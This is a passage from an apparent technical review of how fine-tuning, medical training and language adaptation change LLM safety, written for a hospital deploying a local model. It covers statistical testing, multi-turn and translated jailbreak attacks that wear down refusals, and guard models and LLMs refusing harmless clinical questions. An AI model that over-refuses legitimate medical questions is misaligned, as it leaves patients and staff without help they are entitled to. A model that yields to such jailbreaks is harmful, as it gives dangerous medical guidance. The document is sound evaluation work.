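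Other comparisons have produced very different results. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compares two commercial judges with three people on 80 examples. For final answers, kappa between judges and people was 0.74, and the judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) uses three open-weight judges on about 280,000 answers from fine-tuned models that had received a safety patch. All three gave the same label only 22% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from three coin tosses if each label had two options.

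Two of those three judges had only four and eight billion parameters, sizes that a hospital can run itself. A hospital should therefore check a local judge against human labels before relying on it.

### Refusal and harmlessness are different measures

SORRY-Bench counts an answer as compliance if it gives substantial help with the harmful request, even if it apologizes first. Everything else, including nonsense, counts as refusal. A harmfulness score instead depends on the content of the answer, regardless of whether the model complied or refused.

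A model can answer a sensitive question harmlessly, and it can also cause harm by refusing. Suppose a patient asks how much of a painkiller would be fatal. An assistant that names no dose, explains that an overdose needs urgent treatment and gives a crisis number has given a useful, harmless answer. But if the patient has already taken too much by accident, an assistant that only replies that it cannot discuss overdoses may cause harm by refusing.

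Fraser and colleagues, who ran the fine-tuning experiment with self-generated answers, found similar gaps in real answers. For prompts that asked for hateful or abusive text, they took the answers that the judge had labelled as compliance and scored them with Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates the probability that a reader would find a text toxic. Two of these answers responded to a prompt that asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law. A fine-tuned Llama model made a mild remark about the economy, which scored 0.04, while a fine-tuned Mistral model produced a list of crude insults, which scored 0.90.

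They also fine-tuned the closed model GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, which ran safety checks on the result. The fine-tuned versions complied with fewer harmful requests than the original. But when they did comply, some of their answers contained threats of a kind the researchers never saw from the original. Someone looking only at the compliance rate would have concluded that fine-tuning had made the model safer.

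### One recipe, many scores

Fraser and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how far a safety score moves when nothing important has changed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on 14,624 examples each from Dolly and Alpaca. They repeated each run with five random seeds (numbers that fix the chance elements of training) and saved a checkpoint after each of the run's five passes through the data. Together with the models trained on their own answers, this gave 150 checkpoints. Each checkpoint answered the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts, and the fine-tuned Mistral judge labelled the answers.

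The researchers first tested some models five times without changing them between tests. At temperature 0.7, scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the starting models. Xie and colleagues had found little variation when they ran 26 unmodified models three times each, so a model with stable scores before fine-tuning may not have stable scores afterwards.

A short formula suggests why. If a model complies with prompt i with probability pᵢ, and there are n prompts, the variance of its compliance rate over repeated runs is

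(1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

A prompt that the model always refuses adds nothing to this sum, and a prompt that it refuses half the time adds the most. Fine-tuning that weakens refusals without removing them probably increases the number of prompts that the model refuses only some of the time.

Changing the training seed added further variation. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model's compliance rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 of the 440 prompts, although the data, settings and test were identical. A team that trained the model once could have reported either figure, and a team testing a repair method could have credited the method with a nine-point improvement that came from the seed.

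This was the most extreme case, but with every combination of model and dataset, the model complied with far more harmful requests after fine-tuning than before. *A Calibrated Instrument* also reports more consistent results for two larger models, where runs with different seeds agreed within their margins of error. Seeds therefore matter most when a team compares two fine-tuned models or two repair methods, because those differences are smaller than the change caused by fine-tuning.

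Temperature had a modest effect. The fine-tuned Llama models complied more often on average at 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a single run could have shown the opposite. The Mistral models showed no clear difference.

### When the task, the prompts and the judge all vary

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), from the same Canadian laboratory, later varied more of the procedure in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models with LoRA on five harmless datasets. They argued that most safety studies choose training settings arbitrarily, whereas a real user keeps the version that performs best on the intended task. Four of the datasets therefore had answers that a program could check: GSM8K (school mathematics), Science10k (harder science questions with reasoning), BoolQ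 (true-or-false questions about a passage) and ARC (multiple-choice school science).

They tested safety with 1,840 harmful questions from four sources. The guard model Llama Guard 3 labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, and the SORRY-Bench judge labelled it as compliance or refusal. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard labelled unsafe, first for the starting model and then for the most accurate version on each task.

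| Model | Before | GSM8K | Science10k | BoolQ | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 17.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 5.2 | 48.7 |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 35.8 |

Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell. By the last pass, both eight-billion-parameter models were on average about as harmful as they had been at the start. Only the one-billion-parameter Llama had become more harmful on average, and the smaller Qwen, which had started with a high rate of harmfulness, had become less harmful.

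The two highest figures, for the Qwen models after training on ARC, probably do not measure danger. The correct answers in ARC are single letters, and models trained on them began to answer everything that way, including harmful requests. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. It also labelled a Llama model trained on BoolQ unsafe for answering "FALSE" to a request for help with destroying evidence of a murder. The models had lost the ability to hold a conversation, and the labels made this look like a loss of safety. The opposite error has occurred in tests in Hausa and Somali, where a model's inability to answer was mistaken for refusal.

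A judge's errors do not always cancel out when scores from before and after fine-tuning are compared. *A Calibrated Instrument* makes a common defence of imperfect judges, that their errors mostly do cancel out because they affect both scores equally. That is reasonable if both models write the same kind of text. In the ARC experiment the two models did not, and the guard model made errors on the adapted model's answers that did not arise on the starting model's.

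The choice of evaluator mattered even when the answers made sense. Models fine-tuned on Alpaca generally had higher compliance rates than harmfulness rates, which suggests that they often answered harmful requests in a harmless way. As training went on, the smallest Llama's compliance rate rose overall while its harmfulness rate fell. The choice of prompts could also reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8K, the larger Llama was safer than its starting model on the SORRY-Bench prompts but less safe on the BeaverTails-Intent prompts.

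These results look much more reassuring than those of Guo and colleagues, who raised a Llama model's attack success rate to 75.4% with full fine-tuning on just 100 Alpaca examples. But the two teams used different training methods, data, prompts and measures of harm, so neither result refutes the other. Both are weak evidence of how training on 3,000 nurses' answers will affect the hospital's own model, so the hospital has to test it.

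### How precise one score is

Suppose the hospital gives its adapted model the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts and the model complies with 30% of them. These prompts are a sample of all the harmful requests that people might make, and another sample would give a somewhat different rate. Miller gives the standard error, the typical size of this sampling error, as

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.30 × 0.70/440) = 0.0218

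The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or 4.3 percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with a true rate between 25.7% and 34.3%. Halving the margin would take four times as many prompts.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If they come in related groups, such as ten versions of one question, the real margin of error is wider. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The margin also leaves out any bias in the judge or variation between training seeds.

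Asking each prompt several times makes the score more precise, but only up to a point. With K answers per prompt, the variance of the average score is

(V + S/K)/n

where V is the variation between prompts and S is the average variation between answers to the same prompt. More answers shrink S/K but leave V alone. In an example of Miller's, four answers per prompt halve the variance, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. It would also be wrong to treat 440 prompts with five answers each as 2,200 separate prompts.

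### Did the adapted model get worse?

The hospital mainly wants to know whether fine-tuning changed the model, and it can learn more by comparing the two models' answers prompt by prompt than by comparing their total refusals. Suppose it gives both models the same 200 harmful prompts. The starting model refuses 180 and the adapted model refuses 160.

| | Adapted model refuses | Adapted model complies | Total |
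|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model refuses | 154 | 26 | 180 |
| Starting model complies | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

On 168 prompts the two models did the same thing, so those prompts carry no information about which model refuses more. On the other 32 they differed. If fine-tuning had made no overall difference, a change from refusal to compliance would be as likely as a change the other way, and the 32 changes would behave like coin tosses. The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947. With b changes in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is

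(b − c)²/(b + c) = (26 − 6)²/(26 + 6) = 400/32 = 12.5

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 12.5 or more about 0.04% of the time. The hospital can also calculate the probability directly, as the chance of 26 or more heads in 32 fair tosses. That chance is 0.00027, or 0.00054 if an equally lopsided result in the other direction also counts. By either method, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the loss of refusals.

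Kübler and colleagues use the one-directional version because they only want to know whether a compressed model has become worse. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses the two-directional version to compare its Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B on the dictionary forms of words. The two-directional version suits the hospital better because fine-tuning can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them.

The estimated loss is ten percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of 5.4 points. If the hospital ignored the pairing and treated the two refusal rates as separate measurements, the margin would be 6.9 points. The statistic also depends on how many prompts changed. If the adapted model had stopped refusing 40 prompts and started refusing 20 others, it would still refuse 160, but the statistic would fall to 6.7, which chance alone would match or exceed about 1% of the time.

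McNemar's test compares two particular sets of weights, so even when the p-value is small, the result does not predict what the same training would do with another seed. The test also treats the judge's labels as correct. Random errors by the judge add apparent changes in both directions, which makes a real loss of safety harder to detect. If the adapted model's new style misleads the judge, the errors add apparent changes in one direction, and the test may indicate a loss of safety where there was none.

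Calculating the statistics takes little expertise. Kübler and colleagues have published a script that works with a widely used open-source testing program, and *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library for paired comparisons and grouped questions.

### The smallest test that supports a decision

The hospital should test the starting model and the exact file it plans to install, including any quantization, on the same harmful prompts. Both should run with the system prompt, temperature and reasoning setting that will be used with patients, and each should use its correct chat format.

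The number of prompts the hospital needs depends on the smallest loss it wants to catch. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting that loss, which requires the loss to be about 2.8 standard errors. If 16% of answers change between the two models, as in the worked example, the hospital can detect a loss of about eight points with 200 prompts, about five with 440, and four with nearly 800. A small test that finds no significant change may have missed one, so the hospital should decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept and check whether the margin of error extends beyond it.

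The evaluation also needs several random seeds, but their purpose depends on whether the decision concerns one finished file or the training recipe. To judge one finished file, the hospital can have each model answer every prompt five times with different generation seeds. It should average the results for each prompt before comparing the models, using Miller's paired formula in place of McNemar's test. Repeating the training with several seeds tests whether the recipe is safe in general. The university group needs to do that if it intends to publish the recipe or reuse it for other hospitals. Without those repeated training runs, the hospital must test again each time it retrains, even if only a few leaflets have changed.

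A safety test needs harmless prompts because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. XSTest, a public test set, has 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. The hospital should add its own questions that sound alarming but deserve an answer, such as the maximum daily dose of paracetamol. A rise in refusals on these safe questions is over-refusal, which would directly harm patients.

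A coherence check guards against mistakes like the ones that Llama Guard made. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to another language model, alongside every safety score. For an answer of T tokens it is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

Garbled text usually has a high perplexity. They calculated it with GPT-2, an old model trained mainly on English, so it would be of little use for the hospital's language. The hospital could instead count answers that are empty, extremely short or in the wrong language, and have someone read a few dozen of the others.

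Finally, people who know medicine and the local language should review a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They should read every answer whose label changed (32 pairs in the worked example), because the hospital's conclusion depends on them. They should also read a random sample of the answers that the judge labelled as refusals. If they find no harmful answers among 100 of these, the true share is probably below 3%, because at 3% a sample of 100 would contain none only about one time in 20. This review takes more staff time than any other part of the test, but it is also the most likely to catch a missing warning about ibuprofen.

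## What medical fine-tuning changes

The district hospital could download a medical model that another organisation has already trained on medical papers, exam questions or consultations, instead of training one on its nurses' answers. Most experiments on refusals trained models on mathematics, chat summaries or everyday instructions, and medical training might have a different effect. A model that knows more about overdoses and drug interactions could be better at recognising danger, but it could also give more useful help to someone who wants to cause harm.

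Some developers of medical models start from an instruction-tuned model that already refuses harmful requests, while others start from a base model and train it to answer questions. A base model has no trained refusals for fine-tuning to remove, so the safety of a medical model built on one depends on what its developer adds. Some published comparisons between medical models and their starting models do not separate these two cases.

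### Refusing harmful requests

Many later tests borrow from MedSafetyBench, which Han and colleagues published in 2024. Complying with its harmful requests would breach the American Medical Association's nine principles of medical ethics. Each request is a single message in English.

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used longer conversations in Japanese. For each of 67 Japan Medical Association guidelines, five language models wrote requests that would breach it, and the researchers kept the 1,935 requests that at least two of five other models refused. Language models then spread the requests over several messages, which began harmlessly and moved towards the real request, framed as fiction, history or academic research. The final test had 2,345 conversations of three messages each. Two judge models scored every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

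Two of the 22 models tested were medical models that the developer Intelligent Internet had fine-tuned from Qwen3 models. Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 on average and its medical version 4.50. Qwen3-32B scored 6.40 and its medical version 4.85, so the larger model's score fell more.

Three people also scored 327 of the answers, and the judges' scores differed from theirs by 1.5 points on average. Errors of that size matter little over thousands of answers unless the judges were biased against the medical models' style. Both medical models came from one developer, so the result may not hold for other ways of training. The researchers designed the conversations to wear down refusals, and across all 22 models the median score fell from about 9.5 for the first answer to 5.5 for the third. Few patients asking about discharge medicines would press a model that way.

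Liu and colleagues also tested six medical models in English, and all six were less safe in English than in Japanese. They conclude that the Japanese language does not cause the weakness, which seems right. But the English comparison leaves out the starting models, so it cannot show how much medical training contributed.

In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss in one model. Their test set, MedHarm, has 1,100 standalone requests on subjects such as covert poisoning, lethal drug combinations and harm to a pregnancy. Language models drafted the requests, and people with medical backgrounds rewrote them to sound realistic. About 40% use a professional pretext, such as a toxicology report. GPT-5 mini judged whether each answer contained any unsafe medical content and agreed with human labels on 91% of a sample of 200. The table compares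 four medical models with the starting models the paper lists for them.

| Medical model | Unsafe answers | Starting model | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | 23.9% | Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 59.7% |
| JSL-MedLlama-3-8B | 62.7% | Llama-3-8B (base) | 52.6% |

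Only UltraMedical and Medical-Finetuned started from a model trained to refuse unsafe requests. Out of 1,100 answers, that model gave about 18 unsafe ones, UltraMedical about 673 and Medical-Finetuned about 53. Since both are medical models built from the same one, the way they were trained must matter a great deal. FuseChat, a general chat model fine-tuned from the same Llama model, gave unsafe answers 4.5% of the time, close to Medical-Finetuned's 4.8%. Fine-tuning on medical material therefore need not reduce safety more than fine-tuning on ordinary conversation.

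Li and colleagues present Aloe as a case where medical fine-tuning improved safety, and they credit the safety examples in its training data. Those examples probably helped, but the improvement is over a base model with no safety training. A hospital could instead use Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was safer than Aloe (1.6% against 23.9%). The limit on answer length also varied. Some fine-tuned models could write only 128 tokens per answer while the others could write 512, and a short answer has less room for unsafe detail.

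### Why UltraMedical did better as a robot

On another test, UltraMedical models were safer than their starting models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 language models on planning the actions of a simulated hospital robot. Each model received a description of a patient's room, a list of 11 actions the robot could take and one of 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or show a patient's records on the television. The model could refuse or reply with commands for the robot. GPT-5.4 judged whether the response violated the American Medical Association's principles.

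The researchers compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. The medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, but only seven of the 14 improved, and chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.451). The Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models did worse than their counterparts. Google's MedGemma did worse at four billion parameters and better at 27 billion.

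This is weak evidence that medical training has no effect. In a test that counts only the direction of each change, 12 of the 14 models would have to move the same way for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. Several of the medical models also share a starting model, so the 14 are not independent. Results differ widely between training recipes, and those differences matter more than the average to a hospital that will install one model.

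The two results for UltraMedical are compatible. On MedHarm, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused almost every request, so medical training had many refusals it could remove. In the robot test, every Llama model had a violation rate above 60%, and the average was 81%. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that safety training carries over poorly from conversation to structured commands. If so, medical training had few refusals to remove in the robot test.

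A model that has become worse at writing valid commands might also look safer, because the robot would do less. The researchers gave every model harmless versions of the 270 instructions to check for over-refusal, but they counted only explicit refusals, so this check could miss a model that had become incompetent.

A model's age and size predicted its safety more clearly than medical training did. Newer and larger open-weight models had lower violation rates, and each factor had an effect when the researchers controlled for the other. Many of the medical models in these studies build on Llama 3 or 3.1, which date from 2024. A hospital that chooses one of these models because it has medical training may also get older safety training.

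### Exam questions and refusals

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ordinary LoRA on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The run served as a comparison for their own method of protecting refusals. They did the same with GSM8K (school mathematics) and OpenOrca (general instructions), then measured refusals on three sets of harmful requests. These are the refusal rates after training:

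| Training data | AdvBench | DirectHarm4 | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 65.0% | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| GSM8K | 64.0% | 66.0% | 61.0% |
| OpenOrca | 63.0% | 65.5% | 60.5% |

The paper does not give the model's refusal rates on these tests before training. The nearest figure is an attack success rate of 7% on an unidentified test at the start of another training run. Guo and colleagues reported a similar figure for the same model. If those figures are a fair guide, the model refused about 93% of harmful requests before training and between 62% and 67% after training on MedQA.

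The three kinds of training had nearly the same effect. Refusals were about as weak after training on medical exam questions as after training on school mathematics, so the medical content apparently made little difference. This fits the earlier evidence that harmless data weakens refusals mainly through unfamiliar answers and formats. But the tests used general harmful requests, and a model could behave differently in response to requests about drugs or poisons.

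### Caution and referral

Patients are more likely to describe a symptom to a hospital's assistant and receive a confident diagnosis, or to ask about a medicine and miss a warning, than to ask how to poison someone. *MedRiskEval* (2025) introduces PatientSafetyBench, a set of 466 patient questions that covers these risks. Its five categories are harmful medical advice, misdiagnosis and overconfidence, unlicensed practice of medicine, health misinformation, and discrimination. A judge model scores each answer from 1 to 5, where higher is more harmful. A score of 2, for general information with suitable warnings, counts as safe.

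Medical models did somewhat better here. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 2.2, while Med42, a medical model from the same Llama generation, averaged 2.0 (lower is better). The medical models that the paper examines in detail improved on medical advice, overconfidence and misinformation, but only Med42 also improved on unlicensed practice and discrimination. The paper suggests that continued pretraining on biomedical text may help with patient safety.

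The difference of 0.2 on a five-point scale is small, and an average does not show how many answers were unsafe. The comparison may also use the wrong starting model. Li and colleagues list Med42 as a descendant of the Llama 3 base model. If that is correct, the scores compare how two developers trained a chat model.

A model can be relatively careful with patients' questions and still carry out harmful instructions, as Med42 did. In the robot test, both its eight-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions violated the principles in more than 80% of cases. The hospital therefore has to test both how carefully a model answers patients and whether it refuses harmful instructions.

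### Unsafe answers in the training data

A medical dataset can teach a model unsafe habits even if it contains no harmful requests. HealthCareMagic-100k, a public dataset often used to train medical models, has about 100,000 patient questions from a consultation website, with doctors' replies. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored every reply on the MedRiskEval scale and gave only 27.7% a safe score of 1 or 2.

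In one example, a patient had pain and a swollen, tender neck about 36 hours after root canal treatment, and asked whether to fly and go diving the next day. The doctor said there was no need to postpone the trip, and prescribed exact doses of an antibiotic and painkillers without checking for allergies or other medicines. The reply received the worst score, and clinicians confirmed its faults.

The 72% of doctors' replies that failed were not necessarily dangerous. An AI judge produced the scores, and a reply could fail for leaving out a necessary warning. The scale is also meant for chatbots and penalises individual prescriptions, which a licensed doctor may have good reason to write. A reply that is acceptable from a doctor can therefore be a bad example for a model.

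The nurses' 3,000 answers could have the same problem. A nurse who tells a patient to keep taking the usual dose may have just looked at the patient's chart. If the chart is missing from the training data, the model learns to give the same reassurance without seeing a chart. The hospital's reviewers should ask whether each answer would be safe for a patient the nurse had never met.

Shi and colleagues next tested how much the replies matter. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 45,000 of them to be safer, and clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the rewritten ones. The researchers' safety data consisted of the reviewed replies and others that their selection method had chosen. They fine-tuned two models on different mixtures of safety data and unscreened replies, using the same number of training steps each time. They measured medical ability with HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria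 written by doctors, and safety with PatientSafetyBench.

| Share of safety data | Llama 3.1 8B: ability | Llama 3.1 8B: safe answers | Qwen3 8B: ability | Qwen3 8B: safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 38.0% | 33.5% | 69.7% |
| Half | 21.3% | 55.6% | 34.2% | 78.5% |
| All | 19.8% | 74.7% | 33.0% | 86.3% |

Replacing the unscreened replies with safety data nearly doubled Llama's share of safe answers and left its medical ability unchanged. GPT-4 judged the answers, and its safety labels matched clinicians' labels on 88.8% of 480 sampled answers from related experiments. The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain because the training closely matched the test and the researchers used a single random seed. GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten the replies to avoid the same five risks that PatientSafetyBench measures.

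Training on unscreened replies clearly gave worse results than training on the safety data. The paper does not report scores for the two models before fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether training on unscreened replies made them less safe than before.

### Self-harm, privacy and uncertainty

The evidence on these behaviours is thinner. MedHarm has 220 requests about lethal overdoses and drugs for suicide or euthanasia. The Llama-based Aloe model is the only medical model for which Li and colleagues name deliberate overdose as one of the three weakest subjects. Because these requests are for methods, they do not test how a medical model responds when a patient mentions wanting to die halfway through a conversation about sleeping tablets.

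A guard model could leave someone who asks about an overdose with only a bare refusal. Li and colleagues placed Llama Guard 3 in front of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so that flagged requests received a standard refusal. Unsafe answers fell from 1.6% to 0.1%, but the score for safe, useful guidance fell from 96.2% to 1.3%, because the refusals replaced answers that explained the danger or suggested where to get help. A hospital could reduce this problem by putting an emergency number in the refusal message.

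The robot test has 30 instructions to expose patients' information, and the JMedEthicBench scoring guide covers breaches of confidentiality, but neither paper reports how medical training changed privacy results specifically. The tests also do not check whether a model repeats names or details from its training records. A hospital that trains on real correspondence would need to test for this separately, for example by giving the model the beginning of a record and checking whether it completes the rest.

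PatientSafetyBench comes closest to measuring uncertainty, through its questions on misdiagnosis and overconfidence. The medical models in *MedRiskEval* improved on these questions, but scores from a judge that rewards cautious wording don't show whether the caution is warranted. Researchers would have to compare how sure a model sounds with how often it is right, and none of the comparisons between medical and starting models described here does so.

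### Does medical knowledge make a model safer?

Some safety behaviour requires medical knowledge. A model cannot warn against taking ibuprofen with blood thinners unless it has learned that they interact. This is the best argument for medical training, and it fits the improvements in *MedRiskEval*, which were most consistent in the categories that depend on medical facts.

But medical knowledge does not ensure that a model will use it carefully. The Llama version trained only on unscreened replies and the one trained only on safety data had almost the same medical ability, yet one gave safe answers twice as often as the other. The older *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (2024) also found that models had improved more in accuracy than in safety. The connection between knowledge and safety is weaker still for harmful requests, because a model needs to know about toxic doses both to recognise some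 poisoning questions and to answer them.

Medical fine-tuning does not always make a model more accurate on medical questions. Liu and colleagues tested their 22 models on 287 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam. The medical models were generally less accurate than general models of similar size, and the eight-billion-parameter II-Medical model answered only 39% correctly. Its low safety score is therefore weak evidence about how greater medical knowledge would affect safety. A hospital that gives up some safety to use a medical model should at least check that it answers medical questions better than a general model.

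Li and colleagues claim that medical fine-tuning makes unsafe answers more specific and easier to act on, but their overall figures do not support this. Depending on the model, 77% to 91% of unsafe answers from medical models contained concrete harmful guidance, compared with 78% to 94% from general open-weight models. UltraMedical gave a far larger number of dangerous answers than the model it was fine-tuned from because it gave far more unsafe answers of every kind.

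### Answers that clinicians need

Developers of medical models can reasonably reply that doctors, nurses and pharmacists need to discuss lethal doses, sedation and poisoning, and that a model that refuses to do so is of little use to them. On this view, losing some refusals is an improvement.

Li and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 blocked some harmless medical questions, including one about which sedative infusion rates suppress breathing in intensive care and how clinicians can prevent this, and another about relieving breathing distress in dying patients. Overall, it blocked 98.6% of the harmful requests and 7.4% of 1,000 harmless ones (6.4% according to the paper's appendix). OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 0.2% of the harmless requests but missed more than half of the harmful ones. The harmless requests came from medical exams, so the error rates could be quite different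 for the short, blunt questions that staff ask during a shift.

These errors came from separate guard models, though, so they are not evidence that general-purpose models refuse clinicians too often. In the robot test, the models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average. Across all 72 models, those that refused more harmful instructions were not noticeably more likely to refuse harmless ones. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, safer versions refused more harmless instructions. The researchers did not report whether medical models refused fewer harmless instructions than their counterparts, the comparison needed to support the developers' argument.

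The argument also does not justify most of UltraMedical's unsafe answers. MedHarm includes requests for help with covert poisoning and drugging people for sexual assault, and no clinician needs those answers. UltraMedical was not more useful than its starting model either. It scored 48.1% for safe, useful guidance on these requests, compared with 96.2% for the starting model.

The harder cases are questions that a pharmacist and a person planning an overdose might ask in the same words. A model cannot check who is asking, and people can easily claim to be professionals. A hospital controls who logs in, so it could give staff a separate assistant that discusses toxic doses and keep the patients' assistant more restrictive.

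A prompt that works for one assistant may not suit another. Nakao and Takemoto added a short reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 least safe models. Their average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%, and the smaller MedGemma model refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

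## What adaptation to a local language changes

Developers train and test safety behaviour mainly in English, so the district hospital's model may refuse harmful requests less reliably in the patients' language even before anyone adapts it. Training on local text can then make its refusals more or less reliable. Testing only the finished assistant cannot separate these two effects, which need different fixes. The hospital should look for another model if the starting one was already unsafe in the language, but if the training caused the problem, the university group should change it.

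### Starting models outside English

In 2023, researchers translated harmful English requests into other languages and gave them to GPT-4. The requests got past its safeguards 79% of the time in low-resource languages, which have little digital text, and less than 15% of the time in widely used languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews this study and 49 others.

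Today's open-weight models differ from one another much more than that history suggests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) introduces MSafeTemp, a test covering 60 languages. Language models often refuse to translate harmful requests, so the researchers replaced the harmful words in each request with a labelled blank. A model then translated the sentence and filled the blank directly in the new language. The same sentence with a harmless word in the blank tests for over-refusal.

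The researchers applied this to 200 requests from HarmBench, a public English test set, and a judge model labelled the answers. The table gives three percentages for each model: the attack success rate for the original English requests, the average rate for the translated ones, and the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Model | English | Translated | Harmless requests refused |
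|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |

Olmo complied with none of the harmful requests in English but with about one in seven of the translated ones. A hospital that tested it only in English would have missed this. Llama, by contrast, was least safe in English. GPT-OSS complied with almost no harmful requests in any language, but it refused almost a third of the harmless ones. Only Qwen3.5 did well on all three measures, and even it refused 17% of the harmless versions in another set of requests, most of which were written as jailbreaks.

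Some of these differences are uncertain. The English column is based on 200 requests, so Llama's 13.0% has a margin of error of nearly five points, and Gemma's apparent improvement is within its own margin. On the jailbreak set, Gemma became less safe in translation. The translated requests also replace the original details with new ones, so language may not account for the whole change. Over-refusal may be overstated, because safety experts who checked a sample agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels and thought some of the softened requests still sounded harmful.

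Llama's lower attack success rate in translation has two possible explanations. The model may refuse more often in other languages, or it may write them too poorly to give usable harmful advice. The attack success rate does not distinguish between these explanations.

An average over 60 languages, including German and French, is also a poor guide to any one of them. The models in the table are larger than the hospital's. On the translated requests, the average attack success rate was 15.9% for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 21.5% for the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

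Researchers do not fully understand why refusals carry over to some languages and not others. One line of work compares the activation directions that trigger refusal in different languages. One study found that a direction taken from one language worked in others, but only one of its 14 languages, Yoruba, was truly low-resource. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), a later paper, covers more such languages and finds that the transfer is uneven and depends on how well the model's safety training worked in the language the direction came from.

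### Local subjects

Translating a request about American institutions doesn't make it local. Patients and people trying to misuse a model will name local groups, events and places, so Neuwinger and colleagues tested the effect of filling blanks in the prompts with such names. The attack success rate fell for most of the models but rose for the smaller Apertus model.

When the rest of the wording stayed the same, local and generic details got past the models' refusals about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that succeeded with either kind of detail succeeded with both. A hospital that only translated an English test would therefore miss some of the failures, even if its overall score was about right.

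*ThaiSafetyBench* (2026) reports a clearer effect, with attacks specific to Thai culture succeeding more often than general ones on the same models. The effect may be stronger because these were separate prompts about Thai matters, not general prompts with a name changed.

### The Thai and Nordic versions of Llama

The best-known evidence about adaptation itself comes from a Seoul National University study, *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025). It tested models that companies and institutes had built for their own countries. Two of them, Typhoon from the Thai company SCBX and a Nordic model from the research institute AI Sweden, derive from the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.

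The researchers wrote ten harmful requests and put each into 75 jailbreak templates, making 750 prompts per model. Llama 3 gave 117 harmful answers (15.6%), Typhoon 255 (34.0%) and the Nordic model 531 (70.8%). By these figures, Typhoon was 2.2 times as vulnerable as Llama and the Nordic model 4.5 times, although the paper describes the two derivatives as two to three times as vulnerable.

The test gives much stronger evidence against the Nordic model than against Typhoon. It used only ten requests, each accounting for 75 of the 750 prompts, so two requests that Llama resisted and Typhoon did not could supply all 138 of Typhoon's extra harmful answers. The Nordic model's 414 extra harmful answers must have come from at least six requests. The Nordic model also gave harmful answers to five of the ten requests without any jailbreak, compared with one for Typhoon and none for Llama.

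Whether language training caused the loss depends on which Llama 3 model the two developers started from. The Llama model in the comparison was Meta's instruction-tuned version. The paper says that both derivatives were made by continued pretraining of Llama 3, but it doesn't say whether the developers started from this version or the base model. If they started from the base model, the study has the same flaw as some of the medical comparisons, and its results compare Meta's safety training with whatever SCBX and AI Sweden added. Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for either.

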